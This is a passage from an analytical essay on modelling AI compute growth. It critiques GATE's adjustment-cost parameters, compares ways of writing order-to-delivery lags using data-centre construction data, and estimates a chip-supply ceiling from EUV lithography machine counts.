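| 50% | 3.8 | 8 | 1.13 |
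| 100% | 10 | 27 | 1.25 |
| 122% | 14 | 40 | 1.30 |
| 180% | 31 | 97 | 1.45 |

The defaults cause a problem even in the second row, where the sector isn't growing at all. Hardware there costs 2.3 times its base price on average, and the last unit costs 4.1 times. For each dollar's worth of hardware at base prices, the owner spends 69 cents a year replacing the 30 cents' worth that wears out. At 10 percent interest, the owner also needs a return of 41 cents, because the installed unit is worth $4.10. The hardware therefore has to earn $1.10 a year to justify keeping the stock constant, compared with 40 cents without adjustment costs. The rental prices of late 2025 implied earnings of about a dollar, so the defaults, taken literally, imply that AI companies should have been letting their hardware run down.

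### Testing the defaults against the boom

Companies were doing the opposite. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This measures growth in sales, while g compares additions with the existing stock. But if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. Three weeks later, Epoch AI reported 2.6-fold growth in total capacity, which suggests that the stock is already growing at roughly the same rate as sales.

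In continuous time, 2.5-fold annual growth is a net rate of ln 2.5, or 0.92 a year. Adding 0.30 for depreciation gives a g of about 1.22. With the default parameters, the average cost multiple is then 14. The next table shows the multiple at that value of g across GATE's stated ranges.

| | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ = 3 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 14 |
| χ = 4 | 4.8 | 14 | 61 |
| χ = 5 | 8.6 | 39 | 285 |

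A range of 2.7 to 285 is too wide to be much use as an estimate of the cost of growing at this speed. Even a 10% increase in χ, from 4 to 4.4, raises the default multiple from 14 to 21. Epoch AI sensibly recommends changing the parameters slightly to check that a surprising result isn't an error in the optimiser. But at high growth rates, the cost function itself may produce a large response to a small change.

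The time step has a similar effect. *GATE*'s default step of one year raises g to 1.8 and the multiple to 31, compared with 17 for quarterly steps. According to the paper, different time steps give similar answers if they are short enough, but a year is too long for a stock that more than doubles in that time. Depreciation has a smaller effect. Lowering it from 30 to 5 percent a year reduces the continuous-time multiple from 14 to 9.

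The defaults can still produce a boom because the starting values partly offset them. *GATE* starts with $200 billion a year of spending on compute, hardware that provides 10¹⁸ operations per year per dollar, and 10²⁸ operations a year available for running AI. If that capacity is the whole stock, replacing it would cost $10 billion, one-twentieth of annual spending. Solving the formula then gives a g of 1.28, so the stock roughly doubles in the first yearly step.

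The amount of hardware this money bought looks too small, though the spending itself looks reasonable. The hardware had a base price of $12.8 billion, equivalent to a little over 400,000 H100s. By comparison, Nvidia alone had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, according to a company disclosure that Epoch AI uses to check its own estimates.

The starting stock is so small because *GATE* divides an estimate of about 10²⁹ by ten, on the grounds that AI couldn't use all of the world's hardware. It doesn't apply this reduction to new purchases. With the full 10²⁹ as the starting stock, the same $200 billion gives a g of only 0.51 and net growth of about 21 percent in the first yearly step. Correcting the stock without changing the cost function therefore removes most of the boom.

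### Comparing the multiple with chip prices

One way to compare a multiple of 14 with what buyers pay is to treat the price of an H100, about $30,000, as the base price. Firms would then have spent an average of $425,000 to get each one installed at recent growth rates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that chip prices leave out the substantial cost of servers, networking and buildings, but those would have to cost 13 times as much as the chip to make up the difference, and most of them are needed however fast firms expand.

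Alternatively, the $30,000 may already include the adjustment cost. The base price would then be about $2,100, and Nvidia or its suppliers would be collecting or spending the rest because of the rush. A seller with a 75% gross margin charges four times its production cost, so even if scarcity explained the entire margin, it would raise the price only fourfold, well short of a factor of 14.

*GATE* takes the first approach. It sets the base price from what buyers paid for H100s during a boom and then applies the adjustment cost, which counts any premium in the market price twice. One fix is to divide the cost function by its value at the calibration year's growth rate, so that the multiple is 1 at the growth rate at which the price was observed. With the default parameters, the rescaled function implies that hardware would become 84 percent cheaper once the sector stopped growing, even if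 chip technology stood still, which is hard to believe.

Keeping χ = 4 and choosing a to match a more believable multiple gives much shorter timescales. At 2.5-fold growth, an average multiple of 1.3 requires an a of about 0.15 years, a multiple of 2 requires 0.4, and a multiple of 4 requires just under 0.9. All three are below the bottom of GATE's range. An a of 0.4 seems a sensible central value for a sector-wide cost with this exponent. It implies that prices would fall by about 40 percent if growth stopped, and that only replacing worn-out hardware costs 1.2 times the base price instead of 2.3 times.

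### Why prices do not settle the question

These values are still weakly grounded, because a chip's price can include things that aren't adjustment costs, such as supplier margins, and leave out some that are. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in the last quarter of 2025 bought about 2.5 times as much computing as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. The chips differ in other ways, but much of the gap is probably margin, since Epoch AI counts what Google pays its suppliers for the TPU and what customers pay Nvidia for the GB300.

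Whether the model should include the margin depends on who makes the decisions. A company buying chips pays the margin as part of the price. *GATE* instead solves for a planner who maximises the consumption of the whole economy. The planner counts only the extra labour, equipment and materials as costs, because the margin is a transfer from chip buyers to Nvidia's shareholders. Even a perfectly measured chip price would therefore overstate the cost in GATE, and the true multiple for a planner may be closer to 1.3 than to 2.

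Better hardware works in the other direction by hiding adjustment costs. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) calculates that the later chip did 17 times as much computation per dollar. Expansion therefore seems to have become six times as expensive when measured per chip, even though the cost per operation fell by 94 percent.

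A modeller could try to remove the technological trend. If better designs alone would have cut the cost of computing by 23 percent in a year, but the cost fell by only 10 percent, the adjustment multiple must have risen by about 17 percent. But the usual figure for the technological trend, a gain of about 30 percent a year in computing per dollar, comes from market prices. If adjustment costs rose throughout the period, that figure understates the gain from better designs.

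Prices also understate scarcity when sellers ration their output. Epoch AI reports that leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want to buy more chips than they can get. If Nvidia charges twice the base price when the keenest buyers would pay five times the base price, the data show a multiple of 2 and a queue. This seems to have happened in 2023. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year then, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the stock grew as fast as sales, GATE's default multiple would have been 43. Yet the price of an H100 rose by less than a fifth, from $34,000 at its release in 2022 to about $40,000 in the 2023 report that *GATE* cites.

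Rationing can't fully explain why the price rose so little, because a great many chips did arrive. AI was then a small part of the chip industry, and production lines could switch to it from other products. Fortune (2026) describes AI and other chips as often sharing lines, with the more profitable AI chips taking priority. Someone else then pays part of the cost. Epoch AI notes that demand from AI drove up the price of memory for phones, cars and game consoles in 2025, and none of that added cost appears in the accounts of AI companies. Switching also gets harder as AI takes up more of the industry's capacity, so the same percentage growth would probably cost more now than it did in 2023.

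The hardest problem is that demand and supply move together. An adjustment cost function is a supply curve, with the speed of expansion on one axis and the price on the other. If demand rises and supply conditions stay the same, data from successive years trace out the curve. In practice, chip plants planned several years earlier open in the middle of the boom, partly because their owners expected it.

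Suppose χ is 4, and that in the first year a is 0.5 and g is 50 percent. The last unit costs 1.95 times the base price. By the second year, new plants have cut a to 0.25 and demand has pushed g up to 120 percent, so the last unit costs 2.20 times the base price. Someone comparing the two years would conclude that expanding more than twice as fast raises the price by only an eighth. Without the new plants, the last unit in the second year would have cost 4.10 times the base price.

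The opposite mistake is also possible. Fortune reports that chipmakers are holding back from adding capacity because they fear having to pay for it if demand crashes. If that caution increases, prices rise and growth slows, and a modeller could mistake this for a steep technical cost of expansion. A purchase guarantee from a large customer might remove much of that apparent cost.

### What would identify the parameters

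The most useful evidence would be quotes from the same supplier for the same equipment at different delivery dates. If a chipmaker or transformer manufacturer charges 40 percent more to deliver in 6 months instead of 12, the difference is almost by definition an adjustment cost, and the comparison largely controls for technology and general market power. Suppliers and buyers must have thousands of such quotes, but few are public.

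Surprises in demand can also help estimate the slope of the supply curve for the whole market, provided the plants in operation stay the same. The launch of ChatGPT was one such surprise. US export controls provide others, including the April 2025 extension to the H20, the chip that Nvidia made for China. These controls suddenly remove buyers without closing factories, so changes in prices and output elsewhere give some evidence of the slope. Epoch AI assumes manufacturing lags of 12 weeks for processor logic and 8 weeks for memory and advanced packaging, so a comparison of prices in the following month would show almost none of the response.

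Any such study needs prices and quantities from separate sources, but at present they often come from the same one. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from the company's reported revenue and estimated prices. If the estimated price is 20 percent too high, the estimated quantity is 17 percent too low. Such errors make high prices appear to go with slow expansion, which flattens the estimated cost curve or even makes it slope downwards. Nvidia's disclosure of total shipments limits the error over several years but not in a single quarter. According to Epoch AI, most of the 90 percent ranges in the sales data span a factor of about two. That is far wider than the price changes a modeller would be trying to explain.

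Data on components would help separate margins from costs. Epoch AI already estimates the cost of the parts in each processor to convert chipmakers' inventories from dollars into units. If the price of a chip rises while the cost of its parts stays the same, the increase is margin. If memory makers are charging more, the next step is to check whether their own costs have risen, and so on up the supply chain. This is probably the only way to get the right number for a planner's model.

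Even good data have to cover both slow and fast expansion, because a high χ and a high a are indistinguishable at low speeds. Suppose a study found that the last unit costs 1.5 times the base price when g is 30 percent and 4 times when g is 120 percent. Those observations imply χ = 4.3 and a = 0.44. If the second multiple were 3.5 instead of 4, the estimates would be χ = 2.8 and a = 0.86. At an expansion rate of 300 percent, the last unit would cost about 16 times the base price under the first pair of estimates and about 9.5 times under the second.

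For the same reason, a modeller shouldn't vary χ and a independently, although GATE's separate ranges encourage this. It makes more sense to fix the multiple at the current speed of growth, where there is at least some evidence, then try several values of χ and recalculate a for each. With the multiple fixed at 2 for 2.5-fold growth, a is about 0.7 years if χ is 3, 0.4 if χ is 4 and 0.3 if χ is 5. All three versions then give the same multiple at the current speed of growth and differ only at speeds that nobody has yet observed.

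## Adding delays between order and use

A company that orders a data centre today usually can't use it for a year or more, and paying extra shortens the wait only up to a point. In a model with only an adjustment cost, a firm that pays enough gets its hardware immediately, so the model needs a separate equation for the wait. Two equations with the same average wait can give very different results during a boom, so the modeller has to choose the form of the equation as well as the average wait.

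### Three ways to write a delay

The simplest form gives every order the same lead time L:

hardware arriving at time t = hardware ordered at time t − L

Kydland and Prescott (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, put a delay between order and use into a model of US business cycles. Each stage of construction takes one period and uses resources, and a half-finished factory produces nothing. They argued that adjustment costs alone can't substitute for this delay. Their model fitted quarterly post-war data surprisingly well for such a simple model. However, *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence* (1985) estimated a very similar model and found that it left much of the variation in investment in both structures and equipment unexplained.

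When buyers pay in stages, their current spending can differ from the value of the hardware being delivered. Suppose orders grow 2.5-fold a year, every order takes two years, and buyers pay in equal instalments over those two years. At any moment, they are spending 2.9 times the value of the hardware arriving, because most of the money goes to newer and larger orders. A modeller who divides current spending by the price of hardware would overstate additions by the same factor. If half of each bill is due on delivery and the rest is spread evenly, which may be more realistic for chips, the ratio is 1.9.

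A second form puts orders into a backlog, and suppliers deliver a constant share μ of it per year:

change in backlog = orders − μ × backlog

deliveries = μ × backlog

The average wait is 1/μ, so μ = 0.5 means an average of two years. But individual waits vary a lot. At that rate, 39 percent of orders arrive within a year and 14 percent take more than four. This form is easy to simulate because it requires storing only the size of the backlog, not every past order.

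*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) combines a backlog for compute, energy and data with a convex adjustment cost and prices that rise with the worldwide flow of orders. The paper calls the backlog q, but it is unrelated to Tobin's q. Its equation subtracts the adjustment cost from the hardware delivered, not from the buyer's money. Suppose 50 units arrive in a year, nothing wears out, and the adjustment cost is x²/200 units, where x is the growth in usable capacity. Then x + x²/200 = 50, so capacity grows by about 41 units and the other 9 or so are lost. That loss could represent chips sitting idle while crews struggle to install them, but it describes overtime pay or rush fees poorly. To model those, a modeller would do better to charge them to the budget and add all 50 units to capacity.

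The third form adds a planning stage, during which a company looks for land, applies for permits and designs the site. Economists call this time to plan. Edge combines it with time to build in *Time-to-Build, Time-to-Plan, Habit-Persistence, and the Liquidity Effect*, which models how interest rates respond to monetary policy. Planning costs little compared with construction, so a company can start planning more sites than it expects to build.

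Because companies can abandon projects during planning, investment responds faster to news than the total lead time suggests. Suppose companies have 100 units of capacity in planning and normally abandon a third of them. If they abandon only 10 units after good news, construction starts rise from 67 to 90 units without any new plans. Bad news can cut starts just as quickly, while projects already under construction continue. A model with a single fixed lag leaves out both effects.

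### What a constant delay does to growth

If orders grow 2.5-fold a year and every order takes two years to fill, the hardware arriving today was ordered when orders were 16 percent (1/2.5²) of their current level. The compute stock is likewise 16 percent of what it would be without the lag, but it still grows 2.5-fold a year because a constant delay shifts its whole path two years later.

A backlog with an average wait of two years leaves the stock at 35 percent of its no-delay level, more than twice the share under a fixed two-year delay. The share is μ/(μ + g), where μ is one divided by the average wait in years and g is the continuous growth rate of orders, here 0.92. In a boom most orders are recent, so the stock is much larger if some of them arrive early. Actual delays probably lie between a fixed delay and a single backlog. Four backlogs in a row, each with an average wait of six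 months, are one such intermediate case and leave the stock at 22 percent of its no-delay level.

Estimating μ from a supplier's order book can be misleading. If every customer waits exactly two years and orders grow 2.5-fold a year, the order book is 5.7 times as large as a year's deliveries at the current rate. Treating that ratio as the backlog in years implies an average wait of 5.7 years and a μ of 0.17. This μ gives the right level of the stock, but only while growth stays at 2.5-fold a year.

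The two forms also differ after a surprise. In the next table, orders grow by 30 percent a year until year 0 and by a factor of 2.5 a year from then on. All figures are annual rates.

| Years after the surprise | Orders | Deliveries, fixed two-year lag | Deliveries, backlog with μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 59 | 66 |
| 1 | 250 | 77 | 107 |
| 2 | 625 | 100 | 232 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 250 | 558 |
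| 4 | 3,906 | 625 | 1,383 |

Under the fixed lag, a boom in orders would not appear in deliveries until year 2. Likewise, if orders stopped after a long run of 2.5-fold growth and nobody cancelled, the stock would still grow more than sixfold over the next two years. Under the backlog, deliveries would start to fall immediately.

Delay also changes the investment rule, because a firm has to consider what hardware will be worth when it arrives. In the earlier example, where rents fall by 20 percent a year, marginal q is 1.67 now but will be 1.12 in two years. With a two-year delay, a firm should still order if it pays today's price on delivery, but not if it has to pay now, because at 10 percent interest 1.12 in two years is worth 0.91 today.

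Anyone who adds a lag to a model with an adjustment cost also has to decide whether the cost depends on hardware orders or arrivals. With a = 0.4 and χ = 4, *GATE*'s cost function gives an average multiple of 2 at recent growth rates if the cost depends on arrivals. With a two-year lag, orders are 6.25 times arrivals, and applying the same function to orders raises the multiple to 22. Arrivals are the better choice when the cost represents installation, and orders when it represents suppliers charging more as their order books fill up. If the cost depends on orders, the modeller has to estimate the parameters again.

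### Davidson's delay for new chip designs

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier AI growth model that Open Philanthropy published in 2023, simulates how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Its delay applies instead to improvements in chip design, which come from research spending and take effect after about one year. That figure is an average over improvements that need a new chip plant and those that existing production lines can print immediately. Davidson used 2.5 years, roughly the time to build a plant, as a conservative value and zero as an aggressive one.

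This delay applies to the quality of chips, not their number. If computing per dollar doubles every three years, as it did in the early part of the simulation, losing one year of progress lowers it by about 21 percent. But in Davidson's median results, one year before full automation, computing per dollar is doubling every 0.3 years. At that pace, a one-year delay lowers it by a factor of ten, so the delay can become one of the most important parameters in a model of explosive growth.

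The full *Takeoff speeds report* uses construction time to help estimate how fast spending on chips will grow. Davidson guesses that once the world recognises the potential of advanced AI, this spending will grow at a continuous rate of about 22 percent a year. Davidson bases this partly on the two to five years it takes to build a chip plant, assuming that the industry would double its number of plants in that time. This gives growth of 14 to 35 percent a year, though Davidson admits that the assumption feels aggressive.

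A lead time doesn't determine a growth rate. An industry with ten plants can start ten more this year and twenty next year, if it has the money, equipment and staff. If each plant takes three years to build, the new ones open three years later, at the same pace the industry started them. Davidson said growth above 40 percent would be surprising. The computing power of AI chips sold has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. After removing a 30 percent yearly gain in computing per dollar, spending must have grown about 1.9-fold a year, a continuous rate of 65 percent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Davidson was forecasting all chips and AI chips have partly displaced others, but it still shows that build time can be a poor guide to how fast an industry can grow.

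### Measured delays in US data centres

The best public evidence on planning and construction times for data centres comes from the Federal Reserve study by Brandsaas and colleagues. They used project records from Dodge Construction Network, whose data the US Census Bureau also uses to measure construction spending. Their estimates use 1,711 projects with known outcomes, 169 of them worth more than $250 million.

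| | All projects | Projects over $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| Share abandoned in planning | 33% | 30% |
| Plan to start of construction, average | 11 months | 15 months |
| Plan to start, median | 6 months | 9 months |
| Plan to start, slowest tenth | over 26 months | over 37 months |
| Start to completion, average | 9 months | 20 months |

A large project takes nearly three years on average from plan to completion, though the construction time is estimated from only 48 large projects. Planning times look more like the result of a backlog than a fixed lag, since half of all projects that go ahead break ground within six months while a tenth take more than two years.

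Construction time rises with the value of the project. The fitted relationship is

months of construction = 19.15 + 2.15 × ln(value in billions of dollars)

so a $1 billion project takes about 19 months and a $10 billion project about 24. Each tenfold increase in value adds five months.

To forecast investment, Brandsaas and colleagues took every project on record in September 2025, assumed that a random third of the plans would be abandoned, and spread the cost of each remaining project evenly over its construction period. Builders usually spend more of the money for the structure early on, but servers arrive late, so an even spread is a compromise. In the average of 1,000 simulations, US data centre investment rose from an annual rate of $180 billion at the end of 2025 to $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $240 billion to $450 billion.

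For the later forecasts, the study assumed that developers would make new plans at a quarter of the 2024–2025 pace, at the same pace, or at twice that pace.

| Yearly rate of investment ($bn) | Quarter of the pace | Same pace | Double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 413 | 464 | 526 |
| End of 2027 | 357 | 612 | 921 |

Because of the lag, an eightfold difference in new plans changes investment at the end of 2026 by only about a quarter, but investment at the end of 2027 by a factor of 2.6.

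Up to 2025, the simulated totals stayed close to the US national accounts. The 2026 forecasts are harder to check because the accounts have no separate line for data centres. Brandsaas and colleagues therefore added spending on data centre buildings to computer equipment purchases above their 2015–2022 trend. A fair test would repeat that calculation with 2026 data. Capital spending by the five big technology companies is not a substitute for this calculation, because it covers all their businesses worldwide and leaves out every other developer.

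The forecast ranges are probably too narrow. The simulations vary the average planning time by only about half a month, the statistical error in the average, even though planning times for individual projects differ by years. They also use the 11-month average for every plan, while large projects took 15 months. That difference isn't statistically significant, but the average plan in 2025 was worth nearly $2 billion, about twenty times the average in the sample. Investment in the central forecast doubles in six months, so a four-month delay would lower the figure for mid-2026 from $370 billion to roughly $230 billion.

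Project abandonment also has a large effect on investment. The yearly rate has ranged from about 20 to 45 percent, and an increase from 33 to 45 percent would cut average investment by 18 percent. A few very large projects, such as Stargate, account for so much of the total that the simulated outcomes form two clusters, depending on whether those projects are abandoned.

### Lead times that lengthen with scale

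A constant delay leaves growth unchanged, but a delay that keeps getting longer slows it. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI argued that lengthening delays would soon slow AI companies in this way. Because investors are unsure of the returns, they would rather expand perhaps tenfold, see what the hardware earns, and then decide on the next step. The larger the expansion, the longer they have to wait for the results. An investor who believed fully in scaling might instead want to spend trillions at once. In Epoch AI's own GATE model, the optimal investment is $25 trillion, though the article calls this result dubious.

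| Main constraint | Compute investment by one company | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 |

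These estimates are judgements based on examples that vary. xAI built Colossus, the cluster for training its Grok 3 model, in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion site, at over 1.5 gigawatts, was due to take four to five years. The estimate for a new chip plant includes permits, other preparation and construction.

Epoch AI concludes from this table that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, based on the rise in its spending from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. Adding one year makes it 3.9 years, which is equivalent to growth of 1.8-fold a year.

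OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, so a trillion-dollar cluster requires about 1.8 tenfold increases. The company would reach that size in late 2030 if lead times didn't grow, but longer lead times delay the date by 1.8 years, to 2032 or 2033. Epoch AI puts the date at about 2035.

The article's description of its method, in which delays "accumulate", doesn't fully explain the difference. If that means one extra year for the first tenfold increase and two for the second, the date is still only 2033 or 2034. Adding the full lead time for a trillion-dollar project (about five years in the table) to the original date of 2030 gives 2035, but this counts too much, because OpenAI's existing hardware also had a lead time, probably about two years, which the 2.2-fold trend already includes. Only the increase in lead time should push the date back, so 2032–33 is the better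 reading of the one-year rule.

The rule is uncertain. The article's main estimate is that lead times rise by a year per tenfold increase, but near the end it considers a rise of "only" four months instead of eight. The upper half of the table is steeper than any of these. Lead time there goes from about 1.5 years at $3 billion to 4.5 years at $300 billion, or 18 months per tenfold increase. The next table compares the options.

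| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Yearly growth | Delay to a trillion-dollar cluster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2-fold | none |
| 4 months | 2.0-fold | 7 months |
| 5 months (the Federal Reserve study's construction times) | 2.0-fold | 9 months |
| 8 months | 1.9-fold | 15 months |
| 12 months | 1.8-fold | 22 months |
| 18 months | 1.7-fold | 33 months |

The five-month figure is narrower than the others. It compares single projects of different sizes, but a company can also expand tenfold by building ten projects of the same size at once, which needn't take longer than building one. On the other hand, the figure leaves out planning and chip plants.

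### Whether investors wait for results

If investors really finished and judged each step before ordering the next, growth would depend on the size of the steps as much as on the lead time. With a lead time of 2.5 years, tenfold steps would allow growth of 2.5-fold a year, but doublings would allow only 1.3-fold. OpenAI's spending more than doubled in a single year at a scale where the table gives a lead time of two to three years. So either its investors committed to something close to a tenfold expansion in one go, or they ordered new hardware long before they had seen what the previous orders would earn. (OpenAI also rents much of its compute from companies that had started building earlier, which shortens its own wait without shortening theirs.)

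The construction data suggest that orders overlap heavily. US developers announced almost $300 billion of data centre plans in 2024 and over $900 billion in the first nine months of 2025, compared with about $7 billion a year from 2019 to 2022. By September 2025 they had yet to break ground on more than $1 trillion of planned data centres, more than five times the yearly rate of investment expected for the end of that year. Developers were planning new data centres before seeing how existing ones performed. But dropping a plan costs little, so these figures are weaker evidence about construction, where developers spend most of the money.

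Being able to order before the previous step is finished doesn't by itself remove the slowdown. If companies increase their orders 2.2-fold a year and each tenfold increase adds a year to the wait, deliveries grow only 1.8-fold a year. But a company that can overlap its orders can also order earlier to make up for the longer wait. To keep deliveries growing 2.2-fold a year, it would have to increase orders tenfold every 1.9 years instead of every 2.9, or 3.3-fold a year.

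With deliveries growing 2.2-fold a year, such a company would have about six times its installed hardware on order if the lead time were 2.5 years, and about 34 times if it were 4.5 years. Even if the first 15 months of those 4.5 years were planning that the company could abandon cheaply, its firm commitments would be 12 times its installed hardware. Paying in stages would reduce the cash needed early on, but lenders would have to believe the growth forecast years before anyone could test it.

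Epoch AI discusses several ways to shorten the wait. Better benchmarks might show the economic value of a new system before companies deploy it, developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and very large data centres open one building at a time. The last seems especially important because a company that has opened two of its eight buildings already has customers and revenue, so investors can learn a good deal from a quarter of the project. But a developer may hold back the later buildings until the first ones work.

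The growth of the whole sector also counts against the pessimistic version. The five big technology companies together spent $381 billion in 2025, more than the level at which the table gives a lead time of four to five years. Yet total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. This isn't a direct test, because the table describes a single company, but chip plants serve the whole industry, and the industry's total demand determines when it needs new ones.

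A model of the whole sector could reasonably start with about four or five months of extra lead time per tenfold increase and try 12 months as a slow case. It should apply the extra lead time to orders and let firms anticipate it, since otherwise firms in the model never learn to order earlier. The slow case is most plausible for chip plants. An AI company can reserve land and power years ahead at modest cost, but it is mostly the chipmaker that has to pay for a new plant before demand for its output is certain.

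## Putting a ceiling on chip supply

AI companies can install only as much hardware as factories make, so a model needs a ceiling on chip supply that rises as suppliers expand. One estimate of the ceiling, based on a count of the machines that print the most advanced chips, is about 200 gigawatts of AI hardware a year by 2030. AI companies will probably get less than that, because the same machines also make chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

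### From lithography machine to server

Chipmaking starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon discs called wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Chipmakers install them in cleanrooms, the dust-free halls inside a chip plant (called a fab).

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the processor wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make memory wafers in separate fabs. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which uses stacked memory chips to feed data to the processor much faster than ordinary memory can. Advanced packaging joins the processors and memory stacks into one unit. Other manufacturers then mount these units on circuit boards and assemble servers.

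Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put quantities on this chain in an interview in March 2026. According to Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre processors, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre chips and 170,000 wafers of memory. (The nanometre labels are names for generations of chipmaking, and smaller is newer.)

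### Output as the smallest stage

If every gigawatt needs fixed quantities from each stage, the scarcest stage is the binding limit:

output = min(s₁K₁/r₁, s₂K₂/r₂, …)

K is a stage's yearly capacity, s is the share that serves AI, and r is the amount of the stage's output that one gigawatt requires. Suppose memory fabs make 20 million wafers a year and a quarter go to AI. At 170,000 wafers per gigawatt, that is enough for about 29 gigawatts a year.

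Each stage also needs its own stock equation, like the one for compute, in which each year's additions equal the capacity ordered one lead time earlier. Depreciation, lead time and the limit on new orders differ by stage. In the next table, packaging plants can handle 20 gigawatts a year and expand by 65 percent annually, while processor fabs can supply 40 gigawatts and expand by 25 percent.

| Year | Packaging (GW) | Processor wafers (GW) | Output (GW) |
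|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 33 | 50 | 33 |
| 2 | 54 | 63 | 54 |
| 3 | 90 | 78 | 78 |
| 4 | 148 | 98 | 98 |

Output grows by 65 percent a year at first, while packaging limits it, but by only 25 percent in year 4, when the fabs limit it. The fabs start with twice the capacity of the packaging plants, which catch up after two and a half years. If the fabs had started with four times the capacity, catching up would have taken five years. A forecast beyond a few years depends more on the growth rate of the slowest-growing stage than on which stage is scarce today.

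The formula is too strict over long periods because designers can change what a gigawatt requires. For example, they could replace high-bandwidth memory with ordinary memory, which yields about four times as many bits per wafer. But Patel calculates that a stack of the newest high-bandwidth memory moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory in the same space moves at most 0.13, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

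Chipmakers could also return to 7-nanometre lines, which don't need EUV. Patel thinks they might if compute became valuable enough, but warns that older chips perform worse than their raw speed suggests. The evidence is Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which run some AI models about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper chips. Both come from the same generation of fabs, though, so most of that gain must come from design and networking, and engineers could apply some of it to older lines. An investment model that covers a decade should let r fall slowly.

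### The lithography calculation

A 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, so 55,000 wafers need 1.1 million passes. The other 176,000 wafers average about five passes each and bring the total to roughly 2 million. Patel assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 passes a year

Two million divided by 591,000 is 3.4, which Patel rounds up to 3.5 machines for each gigawatt produced per year.

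Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. Patel expected ASML to deliver 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 in 2030, which would bring the total to around 700. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt of annual output, that is enough for 200 gigawatts a year. Patel adds that this assumes every machine serves AI, which is not the case.

The weakest number in the calculation is 75 wafers an hour. In April 2026, ASML (2026) rated its current model at 230. At that speed a gigawatt would need only 1.1 machines, and 700 machines could support more than 600 gigawatts a year. Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, has argued that ASML overstates speeds by misrepresenting how long a machine must expose each wafer, and the older machines in use are slower, but it is hard to explain a threefold gap this way. Each extra 10 wafers an hour adds about 27 gigawatts to the ceiling, so a modeller should vary this number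 before any other.

For simplicity, Patel also leaves out future improvements in the speed of EUV machines, which would raise the ceiling. ASML expects its machines to be rated at 330 wafers an hour by 2031. But memory makers are using EUV for more of their layers, and if memory wafers needed seven passes instead of five, the ceiling would fall by about 14 percent.

ASML's plans have changed since the interview. In July, ASML (2026) expected to deliver about 65 standard EUV machines that year, planned 30 percent more capacity for 2027, and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028. These increases would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, whereas Patel had expected only slightly over 100 by the end of the decade. The table compares the two paths, starting from 275 machines. It assumes even steps between Patel's figures and keeps ASML at 110 machines a year after 2028.

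| Year | Deliveries (Patel) | Ceiling at year end (GW a year) | Deliveries (ASML) | Ceiling at year end (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | 99 | 65 | 97 |
| 2027 | 80 | 121 | 85 | 121 |
| 2028 | 87 | 146 | 110 | 153 |
| 2029 | 93 | 173 | 110 | 184 |
| 2030 | 100 | 201 | 110 | 216 |

ASML's faster expansion raises the 2030 ceiling by only 7 percent. Even if deliveries kept growing by 30 percent a year and reached 186 machines in 2030, the ceiling would be 247 gigawatts, 23 percent above Patel's. The increase is small because EUV machines last a decade or more, so most of those working in 2030 will have arrived years earlier. For the same reason, chip output can keep rising when ASML's output doesn't. If deliveries stayed at 70 machines a year, chipmakers could still add 20 gigawatts to their yearly output every year.

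Chipmaking capacity can grow faster than machine deliveries. In the July earnings call, transcribed in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), ASML's finance chief Roger Dassen said that the 30 percent rise in deliveries for 2027 amounts to about 45 percent more wafer capacity, because the newer models are faster. ASML also sells upgrades for machines that chipmakers already own.

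### Taking capacity from phones

Patel's ceiling is 200 gigawatts a year, and he points out that the 52 gigawatts a year that OpenAI's Sam Altman wants by 2030 is only about a quarter of that. But if half of the machines serve AI, the ceiling for AI falls to 100 gigawatts a year, and OpenAI alone would need more than half of all AI chips.

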